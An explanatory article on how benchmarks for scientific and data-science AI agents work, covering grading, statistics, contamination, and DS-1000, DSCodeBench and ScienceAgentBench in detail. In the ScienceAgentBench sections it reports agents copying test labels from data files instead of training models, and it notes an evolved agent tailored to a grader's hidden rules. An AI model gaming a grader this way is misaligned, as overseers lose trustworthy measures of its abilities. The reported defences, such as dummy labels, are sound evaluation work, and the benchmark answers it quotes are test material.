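# What Benchmarks for Scientific and Data-Science AI Agents Measure and What They Leave Out

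## How an AI agent is tested on scientific work

Benchmarks for scientific AI agents are fixed collections of research tasks, each with set criteria for whether the work passes. Researchers and AI companies run language models on them to compare the models and to see how much of a scientist's computational work a model can take over. Some tasks require only a few lines of Python, while others, from autumn 2026, start with a scientific paper and require the agent to produce its own follow-up. Most results are still percentages, but the same percentage can mean quite different things on different benchmarks.

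An agent is a language model that works in a loop. It writes code or calls a tool, reads the result and acts again, until it submits an answer or runs out of time. The model cannot execute anything by itself, so it relies on software called a scaffold, or harness. The scaffold supplies instructions and tools, keeps the record of earlier steps and passes code to a computer to run. The full record of one run, including the model's reasoning, code, outputs and final answer, is called the trajectory. Anthropic's January 2026 guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and the scaffold together. The same model in a different scaffold is a different agent and may well get a different score.

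### One run, from question to grade

*DSGym* (Nie, Wang and colleagues, 2026), for example, is a framework that brings many data-science tests into one format. In its standard scaffold, the model writes a plan and a block of Python code. The software runs the code in an isolated workspace and sends back the printed output. Variables persist from one step to the next, as in the notebooks that data scientists use, and the agent can read the data files but not change them.

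The task used single-cell data, which record how active each gene is in each of many individual cells. The agent had to compute the Jensen–Shannon distance between cells from blood and cells from lung. This distance measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and it is zero when they are identical. The instruction also specified using the 1,000 most variable genes, converting their activity into probabilities, and rounding to four decimal places.

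The agent, built on the open-weight model Qwen3-Coder-480B, loaded the file and found five tissue labels, for spleen, jejunum, lung and two kinds of lymph node. Blood was missing, so the agent used the lymph-node cells instead. It picked the 1,000 genes, summed the counts for each gene in each group, converted the sums to probabilities and computed the distance. Its answer was 0.1761 and the reference answer was 0.0668, so the run failed.

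The run went wrong in its choice of a substitute for blood, for which the human experts had used spleen. The printed steps show no sign of an arithmetic error. Nie and colleagues classify the case as an error of domain knowledge, which seems fair, but the task also has a weakness. The question names a tissue that the file does not contain, and an agent that stopped to say so would also have failed, since only the number counts. To guard against loose questions, a second expert had to solve each task from the prompt and the data alone, and the task was kept only if the two answers agreed. A reader who sees only the grade can't tell whether a run failed because of a crash, a wrong formula or a debatable substitute for blood without opening the trajectory.

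### The parts of a task

A task that tests an AI agent on scientific work has four parts: an instruction, the data with an environment to work in, a reference solution, and a grader. Formal definitions differ mostly in what they add to these. *AgenticDataBench* (Sun, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) defines a task as (δ, D, y, S, eval), where δ is the text of the task, D is the data, y is a working solution, S is a list of the skills the solution needs, and eval is a function that scores the agent's output between 0 and 1. This definition adds the skill list, which is used later to analyze failures, and leaves the environment to the test software.

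*ScienceAgentBench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is a set of programming tasks from published studies. In one task, the agent must train a model that predicts whether a drug is toxic and whether US regulators have approved it, then save the predictions in a named file. The data come with a directory listing and a preview. The reference solution is adapted from a study's public code. A script checks whether the agent's predictions reach a ROC-AUC of at least 0.77. ROC-AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. The agent can write a different program and use different tools if its predictions meet that threshold.

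A reference solution gives the grader something to compare an agent's work with and proves that the task can be done. Anthropic recommends one for every task, and adds that when a strong model fails a task on every one of many attempts, the most likely cause is a problem with the task. Open research questions have no reference solution because nobody yet knows the answer. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) therefore had scientists state in advance which conditions a successful follow-up paper must meet, and used those conditions in place of a reference.

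The test environment, including time limits and internet access, deserves more attention than it usually gets. In another DSGym run, GPT-5.1 tried to fit a regression for each of 2,000 genes, hit the time limit, and submitted the first gene on its list as its answer. A longer limit might have changed that outcome, although the method also had numerical problems. Nie and colleagues turned web search off, while Lee and colleagues left it on because they reasoned that no answers to their problems had been published.

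### Four ways of grading

The oldest method is to run the agent's code on chosen inputs and check the outputs. These tests are fast, cheap and repeatable, but brittle. Anthropic describes an audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, which found tests that looked for a script at a file path the instructions never specified, so an agent could write a perfect script and still fail.

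Matching an answer is simpler still. The grader compares a number, a name or a chosen option with the reference, usually with a small tolerance for rounding, as in the blood and lung example. It does not check how the agent reached the answer, so it passes a lucky guess and fails a sound analysis in which one defensible choice led to a different result.

In prediction tasks, the agent submits predictions for data whose true values it has not seen, and the grader computes their accuracy and compares it with a threshold or a leaderboard. With a threshold, models with nearly equal scores can get opposite results, so one at 0.769 might fail while one at 0.771 passes. A leaderboard avoids this by ranking the agent among human contestants, but the result then depends on how strong the contestants were.

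When work has no single right output, graders use a rubric, a list of specific criteria that a person or another model checks one at a time. The test in *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) has 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria for each decision about a laboratory experiment. Rubrics can cover almost anything, including whole papers, but the grader makes mistakes of its own and may not give the same verdict twice. For this reason, Anthropic wants such graders checked regularly against human experts, and Lee and colleagues average four gradings of each item.

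An agent's score depends as much on how the criteria are combined as on what they are. Reilly and colleagues report the mean share of criteria that an agent meets. Lee and colleagues count a paper as valid only if it meets every criterion, though they also use a looser 90% rule. An agent with an independent 95% chance of meeting each of 20 criteria would average 95% under the first rule and about 36% under the rule that requires all of them.

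### Attempts and error bars

An agent given the same task twice may pass once and fail once, so a success rate means little without the number of attempts. The plainest figure is the single-attempt rate, pass@1. The best-of-several rate, pass@k, counts a task as solved if at least one of k attempts passes. A third figure, pass^k, demands that all k attempts pass. If an agent passes a given task with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then

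pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k  and  pass^k = p^k.

With p = 0.75 and three attempts, the first comes to 98% and the second to 42%.

Two agents that each pass 50% of tasks on a single attempt can score differently when a task counts as passed if any of three attempts succeeds. An agent that passes every task half the time would score 87.5%, while one that always passes the same half of the tasks and never the rest would still score 50%. Such best-of-several scores call for particular caution in science because the grader identifies the successful attempt by checking it against a known answer. A scientist with three conflicting analyses and no reference solution can't identify the correct one this way.

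Then there is the noise that comes from having few tasks. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks of a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger pool of possible tasks, and the success rate as an estimate of what the agent would score on the whole pool. For n independent pass-or-fail tasks and a success rate p, the standard error of that estimate is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n).

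For a measured success rate of p = 0.33 on the n = 102 tasks of ScienceAgentBench, the standard error is √(0.33 × 0.67/102) ≈ 0.047, or 4.7 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, so a measured 33% is compatible with a true rate of anything from about 24% to 42%. With 1,000 tasks the standard error would be 1.5 points, and with 15 tasks it would be 12. The formula is also unreliable when the measured rate is close to 0 or 1. If an agent fails all 15 tasks, the formula gives a standard error of zero, yet an agent with a true success rate of 10% would fail all 15 about one time in five.

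Benchmark tasks are often not independent. The 102 tasks of ScienceAgentBench come from 44 papers, and an agent that cannot handle one paper's data format may fail every task from that paper. Miller corrects for such groups with the clustered standard error. In the extreme case, where tasks from the same paper always pass or fail together, each paper counts as one observation. If every paper supplied the same number of tasks, n would fall to 44 and the standard error would rise to about 7 points. The proportional increase can be larger in practice. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found a clustered error three times the simple one.

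A comparison of two agents includes the noise in both scores. If each scores around 33% on the same 102 tasks and their results are treated as independent, the standard error of the difference is 6.6 points, so a gap would need to be about 13 points to be statistically significant. Comparing the agents task by task reduces the required gap, because the same tasks tend to be hard for both agents. If their results have a correlation of 0.5, it falls to about 9 points. Many published gaps are smaller than that. In a re-analysis of one public comparison of several models, included with the software library *evalci* (2026), a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not statistically significant.

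Averaging over several attempts at each task reduces the randomness from the agent's behaviour but not the randomness from the choice of tasks. In Miller's worked example, where task difficulty is spread evenly, four attempts per task halve the score's variance, and more attempts can cut it by at most two-thirds.

### What an error bar does not cover

A score with a narrow confidence interval can still be meaningless if the test is contaminated. Contamination means that test questions, answers or source material have reached the model, either in training or through web search during the test. Tasks from published studies are especially vulnerable because the studies' code and data are usually public.

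A shortcut is a way to pass the grader without doing the work the task is meant to test. In early trials, Chen and colleagues noticed that some agents read the correct labels from the test file and reported them as predictions without training a model.

Train-test separation means keeping a model's training data separate from the material used to test it. The degree of separation varies. A new question may still concern a data file that the model trained on, and a new file may still come from a paper or code repository that was in the training data.

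In statistics, overfitting means fitting a model so closely to its data that it predicts new cases badly. *Unsatz* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) reports an example from an agent that had to work out the equations of a simulated ecosystem from experiments. The last equations it submitted had 76% less error than its first on the experiments it had run, but they produced absurd values when the hidden test started from larger populations. Overfitting to a benchmark is the same failure at the level of tasks, where gains on one set do not carry over to other work of the same kind.

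### Stages of research

Even a precise score measures performance only on the parts of research that the tasks include. Research is commonly divided into five stages: choosing a question, forming a hypothesis, designing and running an experiment, analysing the data, and interpreting and reporting the result. In practice, researchers go through these stages more than once. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik (2026) describes a loop from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis, and contrasts mathematics, where checking a candidate solution takes almost no time or money, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative.

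That contrast largely explains why so many benchmarks test the fourth stage. A finished dataset with a known answer is easy to grade. Experiments are harder, and the two benchmarks that focus on them handle the difficulty differently. In Unsatz, the experiments are simulations, so the agent can run them. In LabBench, the agent only proposes the next step, and the rubric compares its proposal with what the laboratory decided, which may not have been the best choice available.

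Choosing the research question is the least tested stage. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a coding agent chose its own questions and completed five papers on them. AI reviewers rated the papers at or near workshop standard but low in novelty. Nobody calibrated those reviewers against human decisions, so their ratings are weak evidence. The low novelty ratings do, however, fit the paper's conclusion that such agents most need to improve at finding questions worth asking.

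The table compares the main benchmarks. The task counts for MLE-bench, DSPredict and the DSGym question sets are from Nie and colleagues, and the count for DiscoveryBench is from Chen and colleagues. Kaggle is a website that hosts prediction contests.

| Benchmark | Unit of work | Tasks | Grader | Stages covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DS-1000 | A short code completion with one of seven Python libraries | 1,000 | Running tests | Single steps of data analysis |
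| ScienceAgentBench | A complete program based on a published study | 102 | Threshold, answer match or judged figure, depending on the task | Data analysis |
| DiscoveryBench (real-data part) | A finding stated in words, drawn from a study's data | 239 | Judgement of the stated hypothesis | Hypothesis, data analysis |
| DSGym question sets (QRData, DAEval, DABStep, DSBio) | A question about supplied data files | 972, of which 90 in DSBio | Answer match | Data analysis |
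| MLE-bench | A past Kaggle contest | 75 | Leaderboard | Data analysis (predictive models) |
| DSPredict | A past Kaggle contest, mostly more recent | 38 easy, 54 hard | Leaderboard | Data analysis (predictive models) |
| LabBench | A decision about the next laboratory experiment | 20 | Rubric | Interpretation, experimental design |
| Unsatz | An investigation of a hidden simulated system | 80 | Threshold on predictions of unseen experiments | Hypothesis, experiment, data analysis |
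| Into the Unknown | A follow-up paper in a given direction | 15 | Rubric, applied by an agent | Everything after the choice of question |

BixBench consists of questions about biological data, while BixBench3 and Terminal-Bench-Science have larger tasks based on whole papers and researchers' own workflows. NatureBench belongs with the prediction tasks. The tasks in AutoSDT and D3-Gym were collected from research code and are meant for training agents rather than testing them.

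## DS-1000: short code completions for seven Python libraries

DS-1000 has the smallest tasks of the benchmarks in the table. The model reads a question of about 140 words and a partly written Python script, then fills a gap in the script, usually with three or four lines that reshape a table, search an array or draw a plot. When Lai, Li and colleagues (2022) built DS-1000, most code benchmarks with reliable tests used puzzles from programming contests or job interviews. Benchmarks with more realistic code mostly graded an answer by how closely its text resembled a reference, so a correct program written differently could score badly. Lai and colleagues wanted practical questions and a grader that runs the code.

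### From StackOverflow to 1,000 problems

The questions come from StackOverflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Lai and colleagues kept those with at least one vote, 1,000 views and an accepted answer, ranked them by popularity adjusted for age, and selected 4,500. They scored each question on whether it contained example inputs and outputs, seemed difficult for a model, had practical use, was clear, and could be tested. They removed more than half because the questioner wanted an explanation rather than code. They kept 451 questions and added rewritten versions of them to reach 1,000.

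| Library | Main use | Problems | Of these, not rewritten | Share with restrictions on the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | Tables of data | 291 | 100 | 12.0% |
| NumPy | Numerical arrays | 220 | 97 | 36.4% |
| Matplotlib | Plots | 155 | 111 | 0% |
| Scikit-learn | Machine learning | 115 | 46 | 27.8% |
| SciPy | Scientific computing | 106 | 58 | 17.9% |
| PyTorch | Neural networks | 68 | 22 | 27.9% |
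| TensorFlow | Neural networks | 45 | 17 | 20.0% |
| Total | | 1,000 | 451 | 19.4% |

To turn StackOverflow questions into test problems, five of the authors added the missing imports and variables, specified which variable must hold the answer, and wrote an average of 1.6 test cases per problem. They also had to correct some of the answers. For example, one user wanted the table columns whose names contain "spike" but are not exactly "spike", and the top-voted answer ignored the second condition. The authors used one fixed version of each library because a line that works in one release can fail in another. Building the whole set, from choosing the questions to the last quality review, took them about 1,200 hours.

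### One problem and its two checks

One of the SciPy problems concerns sparse matrices, which consist mostly of zeros. SciPy saves memory by storing only the nonzero entries. The questioner wants to remove the diagonal entries. The command `setdiag(0)` sets them to zero, but SciPy still stores those zeros. Converting the matrix to a full one and back would remove them, but the questioner wants to avoid that conversion. The script supplies a 2×2 matrix of ones called `b`, then the gap, then a line that prints `b`.

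The grader puts the model's code in the gap and runs it. It first checks whether `b` matches the correct matrix in type, every value and the number of stored entries. It then searches the code for four expressions, including `.toarray()` and `.todense()`, that could turn a sparse matrix into a full one. Lai and colleagues call restrictions like this surface-form constraints.

Suppose a model answers with `b.setdiag(0)` alone. The values are right, but the matrix still stores four entries instead of two, so the answer fails the first check. If the model also converts the matrix to a full array with `.toarray()` and back, the matrix stores two entries and passes every test case, but the answer fails the second check. The reference solution, `b.setdiag(0)` followed by `b.eliminate_zeros()`, passes both. Converting a 2×2 matrix does no harm, so running the code can't reveal the problem, but a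 full array with 100,000 rows and columns would take up 80 gigabytes at eight bytes per number.

The questioner states the restriction in that problem, but elsewhere the model has to guess it. One NumPy problem asks for 10,000 random numbers from a log-uniform distribution, meaning that their logarithms are evenly spread. The grader rejects any answer that contains a `for` or `while` loop, although the question doesn't rule loops out. Because two correct programs will produce different numbers, the grader compares the answer with a reference sample using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the two samples' cumulative distributions, and accepts a gap of up to 0.1. The most likely mistake is to spread the numbers themselves evenly, which produces a gap of about 0.12 with the test's limits of 1 and e, so the grader catches it only narrowly.

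### How often the grader is wrong

Lai and colleagues measured the grader's errors by judging 2,800 answers by hand. The answers came from Codex-002, an OpenAI model for writing code, which attempted ten problems from each library 40 times each. Of the answers the grader accepted, 1.8% were wrong, and of those it rejected, 0.5% were right. The grader accepted at least one wrong answer on four of the 70 problems (5.7%), and it rejected at least one right answer on the same number.

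This is a good result for so few test cases. On APPS, a larger set of contest problems, another team had found at least one wrongly accepted answer on 60% of problems. Still, 70 problems are a small sample, and the 1.8% is based on one model from 2022, Codex-002, which failed most of the problems, often in ways that any test would catch. A stronger model probably makes fewer and subtler mistakes, and the 1.8% doesn't show how many of those would pass the tests.

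Wrong rejections matter more now than they did then. If the grader rejects correct answers on three problems in a hundred, those errors make up a twentieth of the failures for a model that passes 40%, but a fifth for one that passes 85%. Some such errors persisted for years. Inspect Evals, a public collection of benchmark code for the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, includes a version of the set. The change log on its *DS-1000* page records a correction in February 2026 that removes some false negatives.

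### Rewriting the questions against memorisation

A model may have seen a StackOverflow question and its accepted answer in training. Lai and colleagues first measured how much such exposure matters on numpy-100, a list of exercises whose solutions people have copied thousands of times on GitHub. Codex-002 scored 72.5% on 20 of the exercises. Its score fell to 50.8% when the researchers reworded the exercises or changed the surrounding code, and to 23.6% when they made small changes to the task itself. In 36% of cases where the task had changed, the model still gave the answer to the original exercise, which is hard to explain except by memorization.

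DS-1000 then uses three kinds of rewriting. A surface rewrite leaves the solution unchanged. It might reword "Create a 5x5 matrix" as "I need a matrix sized 5x5", change the example data, or require the model to write the same code as the body of a function.

A semantic rewrite changes the solution but aims to keep the difficulty the same. One questioner wanted to add the inverse of every column to a table, and the rewrite replaces the inverse with the exponential. Another wanted to merge four rows of text into "abc, def, ghi, jkl", and the rewrite reverses the order. Even changing minimum to maximum takes some work, because the reference solution, the tests and every "smallest" in the text must also change.

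The difficult rewrites are meant to make a problem harder. In one PyTorch problem, a model has produced three class probabilities for each input, and the original task is to make a column listing the most probable class for each. The rewrite requires the least probable class, in a row instead of a column, with a particular data type.

The table compares Codex-002's accuracy on the rewritten problems with its accuracy on the originals behind them. The accuracy figures leave out Matplotlib.

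| Kind of rewriting | Problems in DS-1000 | Accuracy on the originals | Accuracy after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | 152 | 53.2% | 49.8% |
| Semantic | 235 | 47.2% | 38.2% |
| Difficult | 162 | 46.8% | 21.0% |

The falls of 3.4 and 9.0 points are far smaller than on numpy-100. Lai and colleagues suggest that Codex-002 had memorised some StackOverflow answers, but fewer than for numpy-100, because they appear less often on the web. The 9.0-point fall may overstate memorisation. People judged an exponential to be no harder than an inverse, but a model could find the rarer request harder without having memorised anything. The 25.8-point fall on the difficult rewrites is weak evidence for or against memorisation.

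Does the rewriting still protect the set? It was a defence against models that had learned StackOverflow's answers, and it never covered the 451 problems that keep their original task. It does nothing against a model that has trained on DS-1000 itself. The rewritten questions have been on the web for about four years, along with their reference solutions and tests, so a model from 2026 could have seen "exponential" as easily as "inverse". For the same reason, comparing originals with rewrites no longer reveals much. A useful check today would need fresh rewrites that nobody has published. (Chen and colleagues, who built ScienceAgentBench two years later, altered the data files as well.)

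It seems unlikely that any agent on the public leaderboard has memorised all the reference solutions, because a model that reproduced them would pass nearly every problem and no agent scores above 88%. Partial memorisation would be much harder to detect, and it could account for any share of the rise in scores since 2022.

### From 43% to 87%

Codex-002 had the best score in the original paper, a single-attempt success rate of 43.3%. Lai and colleagues estimated this rate from 40 answers to each problem. The weakest model they tested, InCoder-6B, scored 7.4%.

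Current scores come from AstaBench, a suite of 11 benchmarks for research agents from the Allen Institute for AI. *AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy et al., 2025; ICLR 2026) divides DS-1000 into 100 validation problems that developers may use to build and tune an agent and 900 test problems for scoring it. DS-1000 accounts for about 1,000 of the suite's 2,400 problems but only a twelfth of the overall score, because the suite averages benchmark scores within each of its four categories, then averages the four results.

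The setting has also changed since 2022, when Codex-002 wrote each answer in one go. An AstaBench agent can run code in a notebook and correct itself before it submits. The simplest scaffold in the suite is ReAct, a loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and calling a tool. *Competing at Every Price Point with Agentic Evolution* (Borthwick, 2026) reproduces the leaderboard as of 20 November 2026, with one submitted answer per problem. With ReAct, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 84.9%, GPT-5.5 84.7%, GPT-5.4 83.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 83.7%. The newer Claude Opus 4.7 scored lower, at 78.6%. No model later than GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 has a single-model entry, so the list lags behind the models of late 2026.

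DS-1000 is saturated for the first four models, and their order is not meaningful. At 85% on 900 problems, the 95% confidence interval would be about 2.3 points each way if the problems were independent. But the benchmark's 1,000 problems come from 451 questions, so some are versions of the same question. If all versions of a question passed or failed together, the interval would widen to about 3.3 points each way.

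The scaffold can affect scores far more than the choice among leading models. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, scored 54.1% in ReAct and 9.9% in Smolagents Coder, another general-purpose scaffold, though its knowledge of Pandas was the same in both.

The top-scoring agent, at 87.3%, was written by Claude Fable 5.1. Borthwick had the model design and revise agent programs over many rounds, scoring them on the 100 validation problems. In the winning program, models from three companies each write an answer. The program runs all the answers and accepts the majority output, calling further models only when the outputs differ. It also rewrites loops as array operations, because some of the hidden rules forbid loops. Some of its 2.4-point lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro may therefore come from being tailored to the grader's rules.

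Another reason for caution about agents tuned on the 100 validation problems is that many of these problems may have close variants among the other 900. Bragg and colleagues do not describe how they picked the 100, and a random draw would have this effect. For example, a question about the most probable class is in one part, and a matching question about the least probable class is in the other. Borthwick found that the scores of two evolving DS-1000 agents on the 900 problems rose at every stage he measured, which is evidence against crude memorisation of the 100. It doesn't show that the gains would carry over to questions from other sources, and Borthwick doesn't claim that they would.

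### DSCodeBench: longer programs and more tests

Ouyang, Huang and colleagues presented *DSCodeBench* as a replacement for DS-1000 at the AAAI conference in 2026. Their three main complaints are that DS-1000's reference solutions are too short to resemble real work, that it has too few test cases, and that its questions mix text and code in no consistent format.

Their own 1,000 problems come from code on GitHub and cover ten libraries, adding Seaborn for plots, Keras for neural networks and LightGBM for prediction. They searched GitHub for lines from StackOverflow answers and from DS-1000's reference solutions, and found 807,198 candidate pieces of code. They kept code that ran on its own, made at least three library calls and came from a project with at least ten stars. A language model wrote a description of each task and a script that generates test inputs, 200 per problem by default.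 Four authors then checked and edited the results. The average solution has 22.5 lines.

Ouyang and colleagues tested ten models, none newer than 2024, and ran each three times. GPT-4o did best, scoring 39.2% on a single attempt and 43.8% when one success in three attempts was enough. On DS-1000 it scored 45.1% and 54.5% on the same two measures. It had no tools in these runs, but it scored a similar 43.7% in ReAct on the AstaBench leaderboard, so the ability to run code seems to have helped a model of that generation little.

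These results are good evidence for the complaint about test cases. On average, 105 of GPT-4o's 1,000 answers on DSCodeBench passed some but not all of the tests. A grader with one or two test cases would have marked some of those answers correct.

The results also support the complaint about format. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open-weight model, solved 0.5% of DS-1000 but 11.6% of DSCodeBench, which is supposed to be harder. The 14B version solved 32.3% of DS-1000. The 7B model's low DS-1000 score is more likely to come from answers that didn't fit the required format than from ignorance of the libraries, and Ouyang and colleagues found that models often returned empty or malformed code. Low scores on DS-1000 are therefore harder to interpret than high ones.

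DSCodeBench's claim to realism is less convincing. Its descriptions spell out the solution step by step. For a function that computes a contrastive loss, a quantity used in training neural networks, the description tells the model to normalise the two inputs, then take their dot products by a named method, and so on. The programs are longer, but the model has less to decide than it would with an ordinary StackOverflow question. The tests also treat the code from GitHub as correct, so a model that avoided a mistake in that code would fail.

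### What the questioner has already done

Someone who posts a question on StackOverflow has already done most of the analysis, including finding the data and learning what the columns mean. In DS-1000, the data are usually a few rows typed into the script; otherwise, a ready-made function loads them. The agent never has to search a directory or deal with a missing tissue label like the one that made Qwen3-Coder fail the blood and lung task. Later benchmarks supply real data files, but a model can answer some of their questions without opening the files.

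The questioner has usually chosen the method too. In one of the difficult rewrites, the model must run a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on two samples and report whether it can reject the hypothesis that they come from the same distribution. This comes close to requiring judgement, but the question gives both the test and the significance level, so the decision only requires comparing two numbers. The model doesn't have to consider whether the test suits the data or whether the result makes sense. When selecting questions, Lai and colleagues had already excluded those that called for an explanation.

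DS-1000 problems also don't require a plan. An agent may take several steps to write the three or four lines of code, but no early result changes what it should do next.

AstaBench gives some idea of how much DS-1000 leaves out, because it tests the same agent on other kinds of work. In 2025, GPT-5 in ReAct scored 78.0% on the DS-1000 test problems. It scored 45.9% on CORE-Bench-Hard, where an agent must run a published study's code and reproduce its results, and 41.1% on SUPER-Expert, where it must set up and run machine-learning experiments from poorly documented research code. It scored 30.5% on DiscoveryBench, where it must produce a finding from a dataset. The graders differ, and CORE-Bench-Hard has only 37 problems, so its score has an interval of 16 points each way. The top of that interval is still well below the DS-1000 score.

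## ScienceAgentBench: programs taken from published studies

In ScienceAgentBench, the agent gets a folder of real data and has to write a whole program from scratch that reads the files, prepares the data, fits a model or runs an analysis, and saves the result. The reference programs average 58.6 lines, while a DS-1000 answer fills a gap of three or four lines. Chen and colleagues released the benchmark in October 2024 and presented it at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in April 2025.

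### Single steps before whole projects

Two months before that release, Chris Lu and colleagues had announced The AI Scientist, a system meant to do research from the first idea to the finished paper. They used a language model to review the papers it wrote. Chen and colleagues thought this was a poor basis for claims about automation. They argue that an agent that automates a research workflow must be able to do every essential task in it, including processing data, building models and drawing figures. They want researchers to test those tasks one at a time, with graders that run the code, before claiming to have automated the whole workflow.

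Failure on single steps is serious evidence against end-to-end automation. If an agent has an 80% chance of getting each step of a five-step project right, it would get all five right only about 33% of the time, unless it noticed and corrected its mistakes. Success on single steps is weaker evidence that an agent can automate a whole project, because someone still has to decide which steps the project needs. Chen and colleagues don't claim more than this. They describe the near-term aim as a "co-pilot" for scientists who can program but want to save the hours it takes.

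### From 110 candidates to 102 tasks

Nine graduate students searched for papers with openly licensed code and data in four disciplines: bioinformatics, computational chemistry, geographical information science, and psychology with cognitive neuroscience. For each task, a student collected the data, trimmed the published program and adapted it to the benchmark's files, wrote a script to check the output, and wrote the instruction. Adapting a program took at least 2.5 to 3 hours on average. The candidate tasks then went through several checks.

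| Check | What changed | Tasks left |
|---|---|---|
| First collection | | 110 |
| Running the programs | Dropped 4 that ran too long or were hard to install | 106 |
| Review by nine experts | Revised 41 instructions; dropped 3 that were not typical of work in the field | 103 |
| Students rerunning one another's tasks | Refined 29 tasks; dropped 1 whose result was hard to reproduce | 102 |

The experts were senior PhD students and professors. For each task, they judged whether the program was a valid solution, corrected the wording of the instruction, and added up to three pieces of background knowledge. Most of the students who wrote the instructions came from outside the field, and the 41 revisions suggest that the experts' review was needed. All nine experts also co-wrote the paper, so their review was not independent.

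The term "published studies" only loosely fits some of the tasks. The paper's references include several online lessons for the mapping software ArcGIS. The titles of two lessons, one on land subsidence and flooding and one on where corals and sponges live, match tasks in the benchmark. Code from a lesson is probably tidier than code from a study, and more people have probably copied it.

### The ClinTox task, from instruction to threshold

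The drug-toxicity task uses a dataset called ClinTox. The task's instruction calls for a "multitask" model, meaning one model that learns to predict both toxicity and approval. It doesn't include the score the model has to reach.

The data consist of a training file and a test file. Each row describes one drug in SMILES, a notation for writing molecules as lines of text. Two other columns cover approval by the US Food and Drug Administration and toxicity in clinical trials. A model that can't open the files can use the folder listing and the preview to write code that reads them.

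Expert knowledge is optional, and Chen and colleagues ran every agent with and without it. For ClinTox, the expert explains where the drugs in the dataset come from and recommends representing molecules by extended-connectivity fingerprints. Each fingerprint is a list of ones and zeros that records which small groups of atoms a molecule contains. The expert also names DeepChem, a Python library that computes these fingerprints.

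The reference program turns each molecule into a fingerprint of 1,024 numbers. It reweights the training examples so that rare labels count as much as common ones, trains a neural network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units, and writes the two predicted probabilities for each test drug to the file. An agent could use another library, another representation or a random forest and still pass if its predictions reached a ROC-AUC of 0.77.

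For example, three toxic drugs and four harmless ones make 12 pairs of a toxic and a harmless drug. If the model gives the toxic drug the higher probability in 10 of the 12 pairs, its ROC-AUC is 10/12, or 0.83, and it passes. With 9 correct pairs, it scores 0.75 and fails. A model that gives every drug the same probability scores 0.5, however rare toxicity is, so an agent can't pass by calling every drug harmless.

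Chen and colleagues chose 0.77 because the reference program scored at least that high in each of five runs. But training involves chance, and five runs are too few to rule out a lower score from the same program. An agent that wrote an identical program would have a one-in-six chance of scoring below 0.77 if that was the lowest of the five scores, and a smaller chance if the lowest score was higher.

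### Four metrics, a judge for figures and a rubric

The benchmark has four metrics. The valid execution rate is the share of programs that run without an error and save a file under the right name. The success rate is the share whose output also meets the task's criterion. CodeBERTScore uses a language model's internal representations of code to measure how closely the agent's program resembles the reference. The last metric is the average cost of calling the model per task.

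For most agents, CodeBERTScore adds little information beyond the success rate. Chen and colleagues set it to 100% for every successful program, so an agent's average rises with its success rate. When successful programs are excluded from their results, the average is about 80% for nearly every agent, from the strongest to one that solved only 3.9% of the tasks. The exceptions are the three open-weight models in the OpenHands scaffold, whose failed programs average about 61% to 70%.

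The criterion for success depends on the task. For a ranking of drugs against COVID-19, the agent's top five must match the reference's top five. For a sleep study, each computed time must be very close to the reference value. When the output is a figure, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scores it three times against the reference figure, and the figure passes if the average is 60 or above. A large part of the benchmark relies on this scoring. *GenoMAS* (2025), which tests a team of agents on the 27 bioinformatics tasks, counts 16 that need the figure judge.

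One mapping task shows how indirect this kind of grading can be. It asks the agent to identify areas at risk of flooding and estimate the damage to buildings. The OSU NLP Group at Ohio State University, which created the benchmark, shows the reference program on its project page. The program calculates a damage cost for each building, but its figure shows only flood depth in blue and building outlines in red. An agent that skipped the damage estimate could produce a matching figure, while an agent that coloured each building by its estimated damage would produce one that looks less like the reference.

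To give partial credit, Chen and colleagues also provide a rubric for each task, which GPT-4o drafted from the reference program and an expert revised. The ClinTox rubric has 80 points: 30 for loading the data, 5 for processing it, 35 for modelling, and 5 each for formatting and saving the output. Fifteen of the modelling points depend on setting up the network with the same settings as the reference program, including the learning rate. A random forest could therefore pass the test and still lose points on the rubric.

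Two people used these rubrics to rate each of 102 programs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, without knowing which had passed. Most of the difference between passes and failures appeared in the early stages. Nearly all the successful programs got full marks for loading the data, while a quarter of the failed ones scored below 50 out of 100. The two groups' ratings did not differ for formatting and saving. All the raters had helped to collect the tasks and worked from the reference programs, so their ratings are not a fully independent check. But the pattern is plausible, because later steps can't make up for misread data.

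### Missing test points and dummy labels

Chen and colleagues made two changes to the data, one against the label-reading shortcut they had seen in early trials and one against contamination.

To keep agents from copying the test labels, ScienceAgentBench divides the data for model-building tasks into new training and test sets and replaces the test labels with dummy values such as −1. The grader keeps the true labels, so an agent that copies the label column submits only dummy values and fails.

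To counter contamination, ScienceAgentBench removes five random data points from each test set. Many scientific libraries have functions that load well-known datasets, and examples of these functions are common online. A model that has memorised an example might call the function instead of reading the supplied files. Its predictions would then include the five deleted points and would not align with the grader's answers.

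The paper describes one such case, in the COVID-19 task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet first wrote a crude program that represented each drug by counting the letters C, N, O, F, P and S in its SMILES text. The program ran, but its ranking was wrong. With the expert's advice, the model switched to a suitable neural network from DeepPurpose, a library for predicting how drugs bind to proteins. The new program crashed because it loaded the data with the library's own function, which could not read the altered files. Chen and colleagues take the function call as a sign of contamination and the crash as proof that the defence works. The function call is weak evidence of contamination, since a careful programmer who had just read the library's documentation might well have tried the same function.

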